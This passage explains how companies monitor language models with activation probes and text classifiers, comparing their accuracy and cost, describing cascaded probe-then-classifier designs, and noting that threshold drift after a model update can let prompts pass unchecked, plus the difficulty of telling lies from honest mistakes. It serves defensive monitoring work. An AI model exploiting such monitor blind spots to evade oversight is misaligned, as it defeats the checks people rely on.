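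A text classifier suits a company that often switches suppliers or reaches its models only through an interface that hides their activations. If the classifier monitors prompts, updating the monitored model doesn't change the score each prompt gets. If it monitors responses, a new model's writing style may change the false-positive rate, so the classifier needs revalidation too. Text classifiers can also be more accurate than probes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best classifier that McKenzie and colleagues tested detected 55% of high-stakes cases and their best probe detected 43%, though the probe needed about a million times less computation.

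Many companies will want to combine a probe with a text classifier. The probe can screen all the traffic and pass only some of it to the classifier, which then decides. In the Gemini study, the best combination let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

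Even in such a system, the probe's threshold needs checking after an update. Cunningham and colleagues calculate total compute as C₁ + f·C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute used by the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the probe uses 0.1% and the classifier 25%, the total is 0.35% when f is 1%, but 3.85% when f is 15%. Drift in the threshold could therefore multiply compute by 11 without users noticing. Drift in the other direction is more dangerous, because in their design any prompt that scores below the threshold counts as harmless and never reaches the classifier.

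A text classifier can read the same prompt as a probe for harmful requests, so the probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute. But a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words, so only a monitor with some access to the model's beliefs could tell them apart. A company may have to make new labels for that kind of monitor for every model.
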